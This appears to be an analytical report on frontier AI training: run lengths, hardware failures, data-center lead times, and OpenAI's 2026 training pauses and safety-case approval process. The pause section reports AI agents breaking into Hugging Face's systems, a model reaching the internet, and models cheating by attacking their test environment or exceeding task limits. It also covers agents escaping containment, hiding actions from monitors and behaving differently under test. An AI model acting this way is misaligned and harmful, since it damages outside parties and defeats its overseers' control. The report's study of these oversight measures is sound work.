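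Failures become more frequent as clusters grow, though probably not in proportion to the number of chips. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on recovering from interruptions, cites a failure every 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 GPUs and every 2.7 hours for Llama 3, which used 16 times as many chips but failed only about three times as often. The two figures may come from different kinds of hardware, though. If failures did rise in proportion to the number of chips, a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 27 minutes at Llama 3's rate, and a developer that needed an hour to recover would never reach full speed.

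One remedy is to divide the chips into groups that train separately and combine their results from time to time, so that a fault stops only one group. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulates this for 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, which means a failure about every 26 seconds. The share of time spent on useful training is 70% with two groups and 93% with sixteen. For 2.4 million chips, the shares are 54% and 86%. The failures lowered the trained model's average test score by at most 1.4 points, but the model was tiny, so the result for a frontier model could differ. On this evidence, hardware faults add days or weeks to a run but don't limit it to a few months.

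### The longest sensible run

Frontier training runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI looked at 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out, and found that training time grew by about 40% a year (90% interval 30% to 50%). Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and more and faster chips account for the rest.

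This trend can't continue forever, because a developer that trains for too long is stuck with old chips and old methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out where the limit lies. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants the best possible model by a deadline *T*. At some time *S* it buys chips and starts training, and it uses the same chips until the deadline. The computing power that its budget buys grows at a continuous yearly rate *g*. The total computation by the deadline is then

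F(S) = H₀ · e^(gS) · (T − S),

where H₀ is the computing power that the budget would buy at time zero. Starting later makes the middle factor larger and the last one smaller. The total is largest where its derivative is zero:

H₀ · e^(gS) · [g(T − S) − 1] = 0, so T − S = 1/g.

Suppose a run lasts *L* years and chips improve at a rate *g* per year. Starting the run one day later, with the same end date, shortens it by a fraction 1/(365*L*) but improves the chips by a fraction of about *g*/365. These effects balance when *L* is 1/*g*, which is therefore the best length. If *L* is longer than that, the developer gains by waiting.

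Sevilla and colleagues first considered hardware alone. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled every 2.46 years, so *g* is ln 2 ÷ 2.46, or about 0.281, and the best length is 3.55 years. But training methods also improve. Epoch AI now estimates that developers need only a third as much computation each year to get the same result, and that chips give 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. Continuous growth rates add up, so

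g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40,

and the best length is 1 ÷ 1.40 ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

The next table uses the same formula to compare runs that have the same budget and finish on the same day but start at different times. "Effective" computation counts better methods as extra computation.

| Length of run | Effective computation, compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
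| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |
| 43 months (best for hardware alone) | 9% |

A developer that trains for two years would end up with less than half the effective computation of a rival that starts 15 months later with the same budget and finishes on the same day. Any length between six months and a year gives at least 94% of the maximum effective computation, so a developer with a commercial reason to release early loses little by stopping at six months.

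Epoch AI's 90% interval for the best length of a training run is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Most of the uncertainty is about how fast training methods improve, which could be twofold to sixfold a year. With hardware improving 1.35-fold a year, the best length is 12 months if methods improve twofold a year and less than six months if they improve sixfold.

If training runs keep getting longer at the current rate, they will reach 8.6 months around May 2027 (90% interval August 2025 to September 2029). The same trend implies a run of roughly four months for a model released in February 2025. xAI probably spent about that long pretraining Grok 3, but the match is weak support for the trend if Grok 3 was one of the 38 models used to estimate it.

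The trend implies training runs of about seven months for September 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out that month. Its full-size training at Abilene probably couldn't have started before March, so it lasted less than about six months. OpenAI may have started training it earlier on fewer chips, so Astra doesn't clearly contradict the trend.

Once runs stop getting longer, training compute can grow only if developers use faster chips, use chips more efficiently, or use more of them. The time it takes to build and power a cluster would then matter more.

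### Objections to the calculation

The formula relies on three doubtful assumptions: that a developer buys all its chips at the start, that it keeps the same methods throughout, and that it cares only about having the most computation by a deadline.

AI budgets have been growing about 2.8-fold a year, according to the 2022 calculation. If a developer can't add chips during a run, this growth is another reason to delay the start, and the best run length is shorter. In practice, a developer can save a checkpoint and resume on a larger cluster. Epoch AI thinks developers can add chips during a run with some engineering work, so it left growing budgets out of its main estimate.

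In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues published a version of the formula in which budgets grow and new chips are added during the run, but the methods stay fixed from the start. Adding chips removes the need to wait for money, but it also means that most of the computation happens late in the run, when the methods are oldest. With the 2022 rates, this version gives 10.2 months, compared with 14.6 months for a fixed budget. With Epoch AI's newer rates for chips and methods, it gives between six and seven months, still well within the published interval.

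Resuming from a checkpoint also weakens the second assumption, because a developer can change the training data or the software partway through. If it could adopt half of all new methods without starting again, the best run would last about 14 months. If it could adopt all of them, only hardware would matter and the limit would be more than three years. But the model's basic design and number of parameters are hard to change once training has started. A developer can also rarely be sure that an old checkpoint with new methods will end up as good as a model trained with them from the beginning.

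| Assumption, using Epoch AI's newer rates for chips and methods | Best length |
|---|---|
| Fixed budget, same chips and methods throughout | 8.6 months |
| Growing budget, no chips added during the run | 5 months |
| Growing budget, chips added as they arrive | 6 to 7 months |
| Fixed budget, half of new methods adopted during the run | 14 months |
| Chips already owned, so only methods improve with waiting | 11 months |

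All of these values except the first come from putting the newer rates into the formula with the stated change. The 2022 figure for budget growth is the least certain input, because AI spending has changed a great deal since then.

The last row addresses the objection that past developers don't seem to have chosen the length of their runs this way. In a set of 95 past runs, the average chip was about two and a half years old, and longer runs generally got more computation per dollar. If developers had been choosing the best length, training for longer wouldn't have helped them. Epoch AI also found that recent chip designs stay in use for frontier training for a median of 3.9 years after their release. That figure measures the time until the last frontier model was trained on each design, so it overstates the age of a typical chip, but it shows that some developers start large runs without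 the newest hardware.

New chips arrive in generations, so waiting three months often brings no better hardware. A company also keeps its chips after a run ends and can use them for the next model or to serve customers, so one run doesn't have to recover their whole cost. If the chips are already installed, the only technical reason to delay a run is to use better methods, and on that basis the longest worthwhile run is 11 months.

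The challenge therefore undermines the formula more as a description of how developers decide than as an upper limit, because none of those 95 runs lasted much more than six months. Sevilla and colleagues also answer the objection that real developers don't work toward a fixed deadline. They argue that if many developers start at different times, the most heavily trained model released in any quarter will come from a run of close to the best length, whether or not its developer planned that.

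Developers have other reasons to keep runs short. One that can rent as many chips as it likes should start late and train briefly on a very large cluster, although few clusters of that size are for rent. Developers are also uncertain about future methods, which is a reason not to commit a cluster for a year, and a company that releases late loses customers. Runs of more than a year therefore seem unlikely at the frontier unless progress in training methods slows a lot.

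### Before and after pretraining

Pretraining is only the middle stage of the work. Developers first test their methods on small models, because a mistake in a large run is expensive. Ettinger and colleagues developed their recipe for Olmo 3 on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to the 32-billion version. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American company Arcee first trained two smaller models on 10 trillion tokens each, compared with 17 trillion for the main model. Even after these trials, Arcee's first attempts at the large model were unstable, and the company had to change how the model divided work among its parts.

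Published run times usually leave out the research and trials that come before the run. DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours, for example, exclude them. But the trials need far fewer chips than the final run, so a developer with an existing cluster can do them while the new campus is under construction. They delay the first large run only if they are unfinished when the campus is ready.

Shorter stages follow pretraining. In midtraining, the model learns from a smaller set of high-quality data, often including long documents. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and solve problems, first from examples and then usually through reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning stage has grown quickly.

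| Stage | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Olmo 3 32B (2025) | Beam (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 54 days | 45 days | 22 days |
| Midtraining and long documents | 2 days | 2 to 3 days | 4 days |
| Post-training | 2 to 3 hours | 9 days | about 4 weeks for reinforcement learning |

The DeepSeek column assumes that all 2,048 chips worked on every stage. It also makes DeepSeek's post-training look shorter than it was, because it leaves out the hours spent on R1, another DeepSeek model that supplied reasoning skills. Even allowing for that, the change is large. Reflection used about 10,500 chips for Beam's reinforcement learning. If all of them ran for the full four weeks, that stage used more than twice as many chip-days as pretraining.

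Post-training is also less predictable than pretraining. The Olmo 3 team trained four versions in parallel for 36 hours to compare values of one setting, then spent another 12 hours evaluating and combining the results. The next step should have taken 18 hours but stretched over several days because the cluster was unstable. Reinforcement learning took about five days, at least one of which was lost to technical problems. In all, 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished model.

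Safety work overlaps with these stages and continues after them. Reflection trained Beam to refuse harmful requests, then tested whether it could help with biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks, and whether it might escape human control. Two outside companies, Gray Swan and Irregular, ran their own tests before release. Reflection's report gives no dates for this work. According to Epoch AI, companies often announce a model weeks or months after training ends. Safety concerns can also stop a run before it finishes, as they did at OpenAI in 2026.

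### Whether one long run is still the right unit

Developers used to pretrain a model, finish it and release it before starting on the next one. Now they can make several releases from one pretraining run. After the first release of Olmo 3, the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on only 224 GPUs, and the result became Olmo 3.1. Beam was still improving when Reflection stopped its reinforcement learning, with no sign of diminishing returns.

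Closed developers also release new models too often for each one to have trained for nine months on its own cluster. OpenAI trained both GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at Abilene within 15 months of the first racks arriving. It hasn't published enough to show how much the two models have in common.

A single run is still a sensible unit for pretraining, because pretraining needs many connected chips at once and fixes the model's basic design. But the length of a run is a poor guide to how often a developer can release a better model. Suppose pretraining takes four months and the developer then adds a month of reinforcement learning for each of five releases. The last release has had nine months of training, though no stage lasted more than four. The developer could also change its data and reinforcement-learning methods each month, which the formula for the longest run doesn't account for.

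Eventually the original pretraining becomes a handicap. At the rate of improvement Epoch AI estimates, a developer could reproduce a year-old four-month pretraining run on the same chips in about 40 days. The trade-off that limits how long a run should last therefore still applies, but it now affects when a developer replaces its pretrained model more than when it releases the next version. If a developer has a working cluster, its next release may need only a few weeks of training, even if its next campus won't open for another year.

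## OpenAI's paused training in 2026: approval inside the company

A developer with a working cluster can still lose weeks if its own managers refuse to let a run start or continue. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier training twice in the second half of 2026, once for two weeks and once for 11 days, and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer. OpenAI decided when to stop, what had to change, and when the changes were good enough.

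### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

The pauses followed two incidents. In mid-July, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, a research model gained limited access to the internet.

In July, OpenAI first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that involved running code or using tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then went through the remaining workloads one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

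On August 7 the company slowed work on GPT-6 Astra for a separate reason. Early tests suggested that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, this level of ability is "Critical" and requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing its own model because of cyber risks.

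Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and the company's August post on pacing. The dates of the last pause come from The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

| What OpenAI held back | Began | Ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | After the July incident | Announced August 18 | 2 weeks |
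| Largest planned reinforcement-learning run | After the July incident | August 28 | More than 2 weeks, at most about 6 |
| Parts of Astra's development and release | August 7 | Release on September 3 | 27 days |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | About September 20 | October 1 | 11 days |

The second row is the least certain. In August OpenAI called the run "planned", but in September it wrote that it had "restarted" the run, so it isn't clear whether the company had interrupted the run or postponed its start. OpenAI also didn't say when the hold began. The run was for future versions of Astra, which explains how Astra itself could come out only six days after the run restarted.

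Neither pause stopped all work at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued during the first pause. Some small experimental runs were still on hold on September 1, after the largest run had resumed, probably because OpenAI moved each workload to the new security standard separately.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its task. Holding back the release could cost OpenAI more than either pause in training, because by then the company had already paid for much of the model's training.

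### How fast a run can stop

Stopping a run is quick once someone decides to do it. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, a dangerous run should stop within about an hour of the first warning. The company's monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

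That hour is a target, and it starts only when monitoring detects something. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement-learning runs, and did not cover every training run or test in which models used tools. OpenAI concedes in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. So the most important delay is probably between the first misbehavior and the first alert.

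Restarting from a checkpoint is also quick, as Beam's run showed, so nearly all of a two-week hold is time for repairs, tests and decisions.

### What had to change before training resumed

For the August restart, OpenAI required stronger isolation for any workload that ran code written by a model, and tighter limits on internet connections. It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. It also wanted more evidence that its models behave as intended, which it gathered from smaller runs while the largest was paused.

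One example of that evidence is a test for Astra in which OpenAI gave models very hard tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already knew about. The problems with GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks later suggest that good results for one model are weak evidence about the next.

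OpenAI had used the same sequence before on a smaller scale. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on July 20, 2026, describes how a model built for long tasks failed in ways that existing tests did not capture. OpenAI suspended employees' access to the model, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring, and then restored limited access.

The second pause began about 23 days after the largest run restarted on August 28, so the August requirements were either too weak or not yet in place everywhere. For the second restart, OpenAI added a more demanding check in which teams of agents tried to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and ways to reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions, and improved its systems for monitoring models and shutting them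 down. It found no easy route to the internet that would also have hidden the agents' activity from its monitors.

OpenAI judged those repairs itself. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, reported further vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year. One vulnerability could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI announced on October 23 that training had resumed 22 days earlier. That delay was twice as long as the pause itself.

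### Who approves a run

According to AiNews, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of employees, reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide. For Astra, OpenAI added a mandatory alignment test before more of its employees could use the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, mainly covers models the company has already released, and some it uses internally. None of these arrangements was a regular approval step for each stretch of training.

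On September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases to argue that a system is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's proposal applies the idea during training, while the model is still changing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training it.

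卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article, gives a detailed account of the procedure:

1. The training team writes the safety case, which covers the model's alignment training, the containment of its agents, and live monitoring.
2. Someone else writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and estimates the risk independently. The training team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run alone.
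4. During the run, training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. If a new problem could invalidate the safety case, OpenAI has to start a prepared plan for pausing all the runs concerned.

Individual vetoes make it harder for a majority under commercial pressure to overrule the head of safety. They help less if all the reviewers answer to the same chief executive. The guidelines hold the leaders of a training run directly responsible for its safety case, and this counts in their performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, must also be able to see the safety case.

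The argument inside a safety case can be fragile, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that one agent session in 100 includes an attempt to escape, that containment fails against one attempt in 100, and that monitoring misses one escape in ten. If the three layers fail independently, the chance of an unnoticed escape is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1 in 100,000 sessions,

or about ten in a run with a million sessions. But if an agent that can escape can also evade the monitoring, the last factor becomes 1 and the run has about 100 unnoticed escapes. A safety case therefore has to show that the layers don't share weaknesses, which is why the flaw that METR and Redwood found in the monitoring matters.

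The first factor is hard to measure as well, because a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. OpenAI wants developers to track how often this happens and to set limits that would block a run. It also recommends that the automated graders in training never see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to hide its intentions from the monitors, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, according to the same article.

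OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, and it was still introducing the guidelines when it published them. Training resumed three days later, so some of the restarted runs probably lacked a complete safety case.

Three American government agencies have since recommended something similar in voluntary guidance, which still leaves approval with the developer. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the October 16 guidance advises developers to start or resume training only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk, and to check that monitoring and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agents.

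### Anthropic's partial pause

On August 14, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In February, Anthropic had dropped an earlier promise to stop training if its models outgrew its safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported.

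Even so, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its August 31 post. An environment is a set of tasks and the software in which the model attempts them. A single run can use many environments, so a developer can remove the risky ones and keep the cluster training on the rest, though the model then learns some skills later.

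This kind of pause is less disruptive than OpenAI's and easier to sustain, but it protects outsiders only if the developer can tell in advance which environments are dangerous. OpenAI did not need to make that judgment, because it halted reinforcement learning on a whole group of models and let workloads resume after checking them.

### What a hold costs

OpenAI's holds were short compared with construction. Even a six-week hold is less than a tenth of the 483 days that the first building at Abilene took to build. But a hold on a finished cluster delays the run by the hold's full length, and a two-week hold would have lengthened Beam's reinforcement learning by half.

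The cost is harder to estimate. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the July incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Idle chips would cost much more. Anthropic's rent in Memphis works out at about $3,850 per GPU a month, and at that rate 100,000 idle GPUs would waste around $180 million in two weeks. OpenAI could have used its chips for smaller experiments or customer requests, in which case it surely lost less than that per 100,000 GPUs.

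The lasting delay may come from monitoring, which OpenAI estimates adds roughly 20% to the computation being monitored. If a run consisted entirely of monitored work on a fixed number of chips, ten weeks of training would take twelve. That two-week delay would equal the August pause but recur with every run. The real slowdown is smaller because reinforcement learning also uses computation to update the model, which isn't monitored.

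These drawbacks are modest if the holds prevent serious harm, and some evidence suggests they can. The Hugging Face incident happened during development, so a review before release would have come too late. The second pause also revealed weaknesses that would otherwise have remained while the company trained more capable models. An internal hold also has a practical advantage, because the people who run the cluster can stop it within hours and know which workloads are affected.

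### Holds under competition

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of a company post, reports that OpenAI wants shared rules because a developer that holds back alone can fall behind. OpenAI said its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. It also wrote in its Preparedness Framework that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to check the facts carefully first. That clause may change, because OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

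The 2026 holds were a fairly mild test of this worry. No training hold is known to have lasted more than about six weeks, and Anthropic was probably restricting some of its own training at about the same time. OpenAI was also under public scrutiny, which made it less attractive to carry on as usual. Still, OpenAI stopped training again less than a month after restarting its largest run and gave up a planned release, both while preparing for a stock market listing. Competition had not made its safety rules meaningless, but OpenAI has yet to face a hold of several months while a rival pulls ahead.

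Outside assessors could make it harder to end such a hold too early. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports, but it can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised evaluators.

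The published terms cover what the assessors may see and publish, and don't mention any power to stop a run. A four-month assessment is also about eleven times as long as OpenAI's second pause. Unless assessors are already at work when an incident happens, OpenAI could find the problem, fix it and resume training before they finished their first report.

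## What the cases share, and whether the delay grows with scale

The table below puts the main cases side by side. Sizes are in H100-equivalents unless the row names another unit.

| Project | Starting event | Finishing event | Months | Size | Step on the critical path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | First site work | First cluster running | 4 | 100,000 | Refitting the factory |
| Colossus 2, first cluster | Land clearing | First cluster running | 8 | 278,000 | Probably connecting the turbines |
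| Colossus 2, June 2026 | Land clearing | Four times that capacity running | 15.5 | 1,112,000 | Adding power and cooling |
| Abilene, Building 1 | Land clearing | Building running | 16 | 127,000 | Construction |
| Abilene, all eight buildings | Land clearing | Last building running | 29 (estimate) | 1,019,000 | Later start on six buildings, perhaps also the new substation |
| New Carlisle, Buildings 1 to 7 | Land clearing | Buildings running | 16 | 300,000 | Construction |
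| Port Washington, first stage | Start of construction | Partial grid power | 30 (forecast) | 215 MW of IT power | Review and building of the power line |
| Anthropic's orders | Order | Delivery | 12 to 18 | Varies | Queues for chips or powered buildings |
| Anthropic's rental in Memphis | Announcement | All chips due | 2 | 325,000 GPUs | Handover |
| OpenAI's largest planned run | July incident | Run restarts | at most 1.5 | One run | Safeguards and run approval |

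The quick projects all used something that already existed, such as an empty factory in Memphis, a substation at Abilene, spare grid capacity at New Carlisle or, in Anthropic's case, a whole cluster. The Port Washington campus has to wait for new power lines.

Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) summarizes a February report by Sightline Climate that covers a wider sample of data centers. The report puts typical build times at 12 to 18 months and finds that developers with early contracts for power and equipment are opening sites quickly. The 16 months at Abilene and New Carlisle are therefore within the typical range, while xAI's four and eight months are unusually short.

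The same report forecast that many sites due in 2026 would open late, but this is weak evidence that construction is slowing. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) cites Sightline's count of 140 projects due that year, totaling 16 gigawatts. Only five gigawatts were under construction in February, according to Axios. A typical project that broke ground in March 2026 would open between March and September 2027, so many of the announced dates were unrealistic from the start. Over six months, SemiAnalysis, which discounts such announcements, changed its forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 by only about 1% for sites that the large cloud companies build themselves and under 5% for sites they lease.

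### Size and time in the cases

Larger clusters took longer. xAI needed 11 more months for the 1.11 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 than for the 100,000 at Colossus 1, or about 11 months for each tenfold increase in capacity. At Abilene, going from one building to eight took another 13 months, or about 15 months per tenfold increase. New Carlisle grew much more slowly after its first seven buildings, taking about three years per tenfold increase, though Amazon may not have been trying to fill the whole site quickly.

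But the choice of site and power supply mattered more than size. Colossus 2 took 15.5 months and the full Abilene campus took 29, though they have roughly the same capacity.

The wait for a campus's first phase doesn't seem to grow much with the campus's planned size. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, should eventually have 3.6 million H100-equivalents, three and a half times as many as Abilene, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*. Crews began clearing land on August 1, 2025, and Epoch AI expects the first 310,000 H100-equivalents in January 2027, a wait of 17 months, compared with 16 for the first building at Abilene.

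The date is still a forecast. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that images from early April showed six cleared plots at Shackelford, with signs of building on only one. The first building was planned for the second half of 2026, but SynMax thought 2027 was more realistic. The companies said they were on schedule.

On this evidence, a larger campus delays the largest possible training run much more than it delays the first one.

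### The case for lengthening lead times

In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that lead times would slow the growth of AI computing. The argument concerns a developer's compute stock (all the AI chips it can use at a given time) and has three premises.

The first is that investors increase their spending in steps, because the returns are uncertain and the sums are enormous. The second phase of Colossus 1 alone needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a thousandfold increase would cost at least $10 trillion. Under one economic model, GATE, investing $25 trillion in AI immediately would be justified, but Epoch calls that result dubious. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centers in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Investors are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase and then decide whether to continue.

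The next premise is that investors wait for the results of each step before deciding on the following one. They don't know what their money earned until the developer has built the cluster, trained a model and sold it, so a longer lead time also delays that decision.

The last premise is that larger steps run into slower constraints. Epoch estimates the lead time for each one.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time | Evidence |
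|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about 0 | Cloud companies take reservations at a few days' notice |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years | Meta took six months to add 10,000 chips to a cluster |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years | Usual time for such projects; Colossus 1 was an exception |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years | Large US power plants have taken 2 to 6 years |
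| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years | Equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years | About 3 years of construction for TSMC in Arizona, plus earlier work |

A chip factory takes so long because the building is only part of the job. Most of the equipment for an upgrade comes from the Dutch company ASML. After delivery, engineers have to install it and raise the share of working chips to a profitable level. Building a new factory in the United States took about two and a half years on average between 2010 and 2020, not counting permits. Federal environmental reviews averaged four and a half years for much of that decade, though Epoch expects them to be less of an obstacle now.

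Epoch concludes from this table that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. The table supports that number, since a straight line through the middle of each range rises by about one year per tenfold increase. Without the new chip factory, which is the slowest and most speculative entry, the line rises by only nine months.

That entry also seems to come too early in the table. Epoch estimates that Colossus 2 cost $35.8 billion for 1.11 million H100-equivalents. At that price, $300 billion buys about 9.3 million, far fewer than the tens or hundreds of millions of chips Epoch assumed it might mean. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. So one developer could probably spend $300 billion on compute without anyone building a factory to supply it, as long as it could outbid the other customers.

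### Where the premises are weak

The premise about waiting fits the cases worst. Crusoe and its partners started the last six buildings at Abilene in March 2025, about three months before the first racks reached the site. Anthropic has signed contracts for years of capacity that it can't yet use. Investors don't need to see the results from a new cluster if they can judge by the revenue from existing models. Epoch mentions a related possibility, that investors could use better benchmarks to estimate what a model is worth before its release.

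Still, developers reconsider between steps, as OpenAI did when it dropped the Abilene expansion. The premise is reasonable if it means investors adjust to results, but too strong if it means nobody orders the next cluster until the last one has paid off.

Another difficulty is that a developer can split a large expansion among several sites. A company that wants $150 billion of new compute can build ten $15 billion campuses at the same time, each with the lead time of a $15 billion campus. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI already has work under way at seven American Stargate sites. When an expansion is split this way, the delay grows with its size only if the sites compete for something scarce, such as chips, turbines, electricians or grid connections.

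That competition is probably the strongest reason to expect longer lead times. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that spending $2 trillion a year on data centers requires other companies to produce $2 trillion worth of components, down to copper wire and transformers. Suppliers would need new factories, which at ordinary profit margins are worth building only if demand lasts for 10 to 30 years. A supplier that doubts demand will last that long will expand late or not at all, and its customers will wait longer. The quick projects have also used up some of the best sites, and Amazon is struggling to find more.

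In this version of the argument, lead times depend on how much the whole industry is building, so a small developer would face the same queues as a large one. A developer with early contracts could avoid them for a while.

### What a longer delay does to growth

A long but constant lead time doesn't slow growth. Suppose a developer orders a cluster every January, each 2.2 times as large as the last, and every order takes 18 months. A cluster then opens every July, and capacity still grows 2.2-fold a year.

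If each order takes four months longer than the one before, the clusters open 16 months apart instead of 12, and growth falls from 2.2-fold to about 1.8-fold a year. A 2.2-fold increase is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so the delay grows by about one year for each tenfold increase.

Epoch used 2.2-fold as OpenAI's growth rate. At that rate a tenfold increase takes

ln 10 ÷ ln 2.2 ≈ 2.9 years.

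Adding a year means a tenfold increase takes 3.9 years, so the yearly growth factor becomes 10^(1/3.9), or about 1.8. The next table shows this calculation for OpenAI's stock, which Epoch put at more than $15 billion in September 2025.

| Added lead time per tenfold | Years per tenfold | Growth per year | Stock reaches $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 2.2-fold | Early 2031 |
| 4 months | 3.3 | 2.0-fold | Mid-2031 |
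| 8 months | 3.6 | 1.9-fold | Early 2032 |
| 1 year | 3.9 | 1.8-fold | Late 2032 |

Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes about 1.8 tenfold increases, so an extra year for each one would delay the trillion-dollar cluster by less than two years. Epoch, however, expects it around 2035 instead of 2030, five years later.

Most likely, the extra wait applies to every step and accumulates. If the stock grows 2.2-fold per step, and each step takes a year plus all the lead time added so far, the first six steps last 1.0, 1.3, 1.7, 2.0, 2.4 and 2.7 years. The stock then passes $1 trillion during the sixth step, after 9.3 years, around the beginning of 2035. This matches Epoch's date and its remark that the delays accumulate, but the article describes the adjustment only in words, so the match could be a coincidence.

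The table's date of late 2032 assumes that developers keep ordering on schedule and only the deliveries slip. The 2035 date assumes that they finish each step before starting the next, and in that calculation growth slows to about 1.3-fold a year in the sixth step. Developers in the documented cases overlapped their steps, so late 2032 is the better estimate on Epoch's assumptions.

Epoch also gives two values for the main assumption. Most of the article uses one year per tenfold increase, but near the end it describes four months as a possible smaller effect "instead of 8 months", without explaining the change. In the simple calculation, using eight months instead of a year brings the trillion-dollar date forward by about seven months, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the growth rate.

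The effect on training runs would come later. Epoch thought developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. Lead times could also shrink if a government paid for a crash program, developers applied for permits before they had the money, or robots eventually sped up construction. Epoch acknowledged there was little evidence on how much time extra money can save, but it still expected a slowdown.

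### Growth since the forecast

Fourteen months later, spending is growing faster. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Over 14 months, 2.2-fold yearly growth multiplies spending by 2.5, 1.8-fold growth by 2.0, and threefold growth by 3.6.

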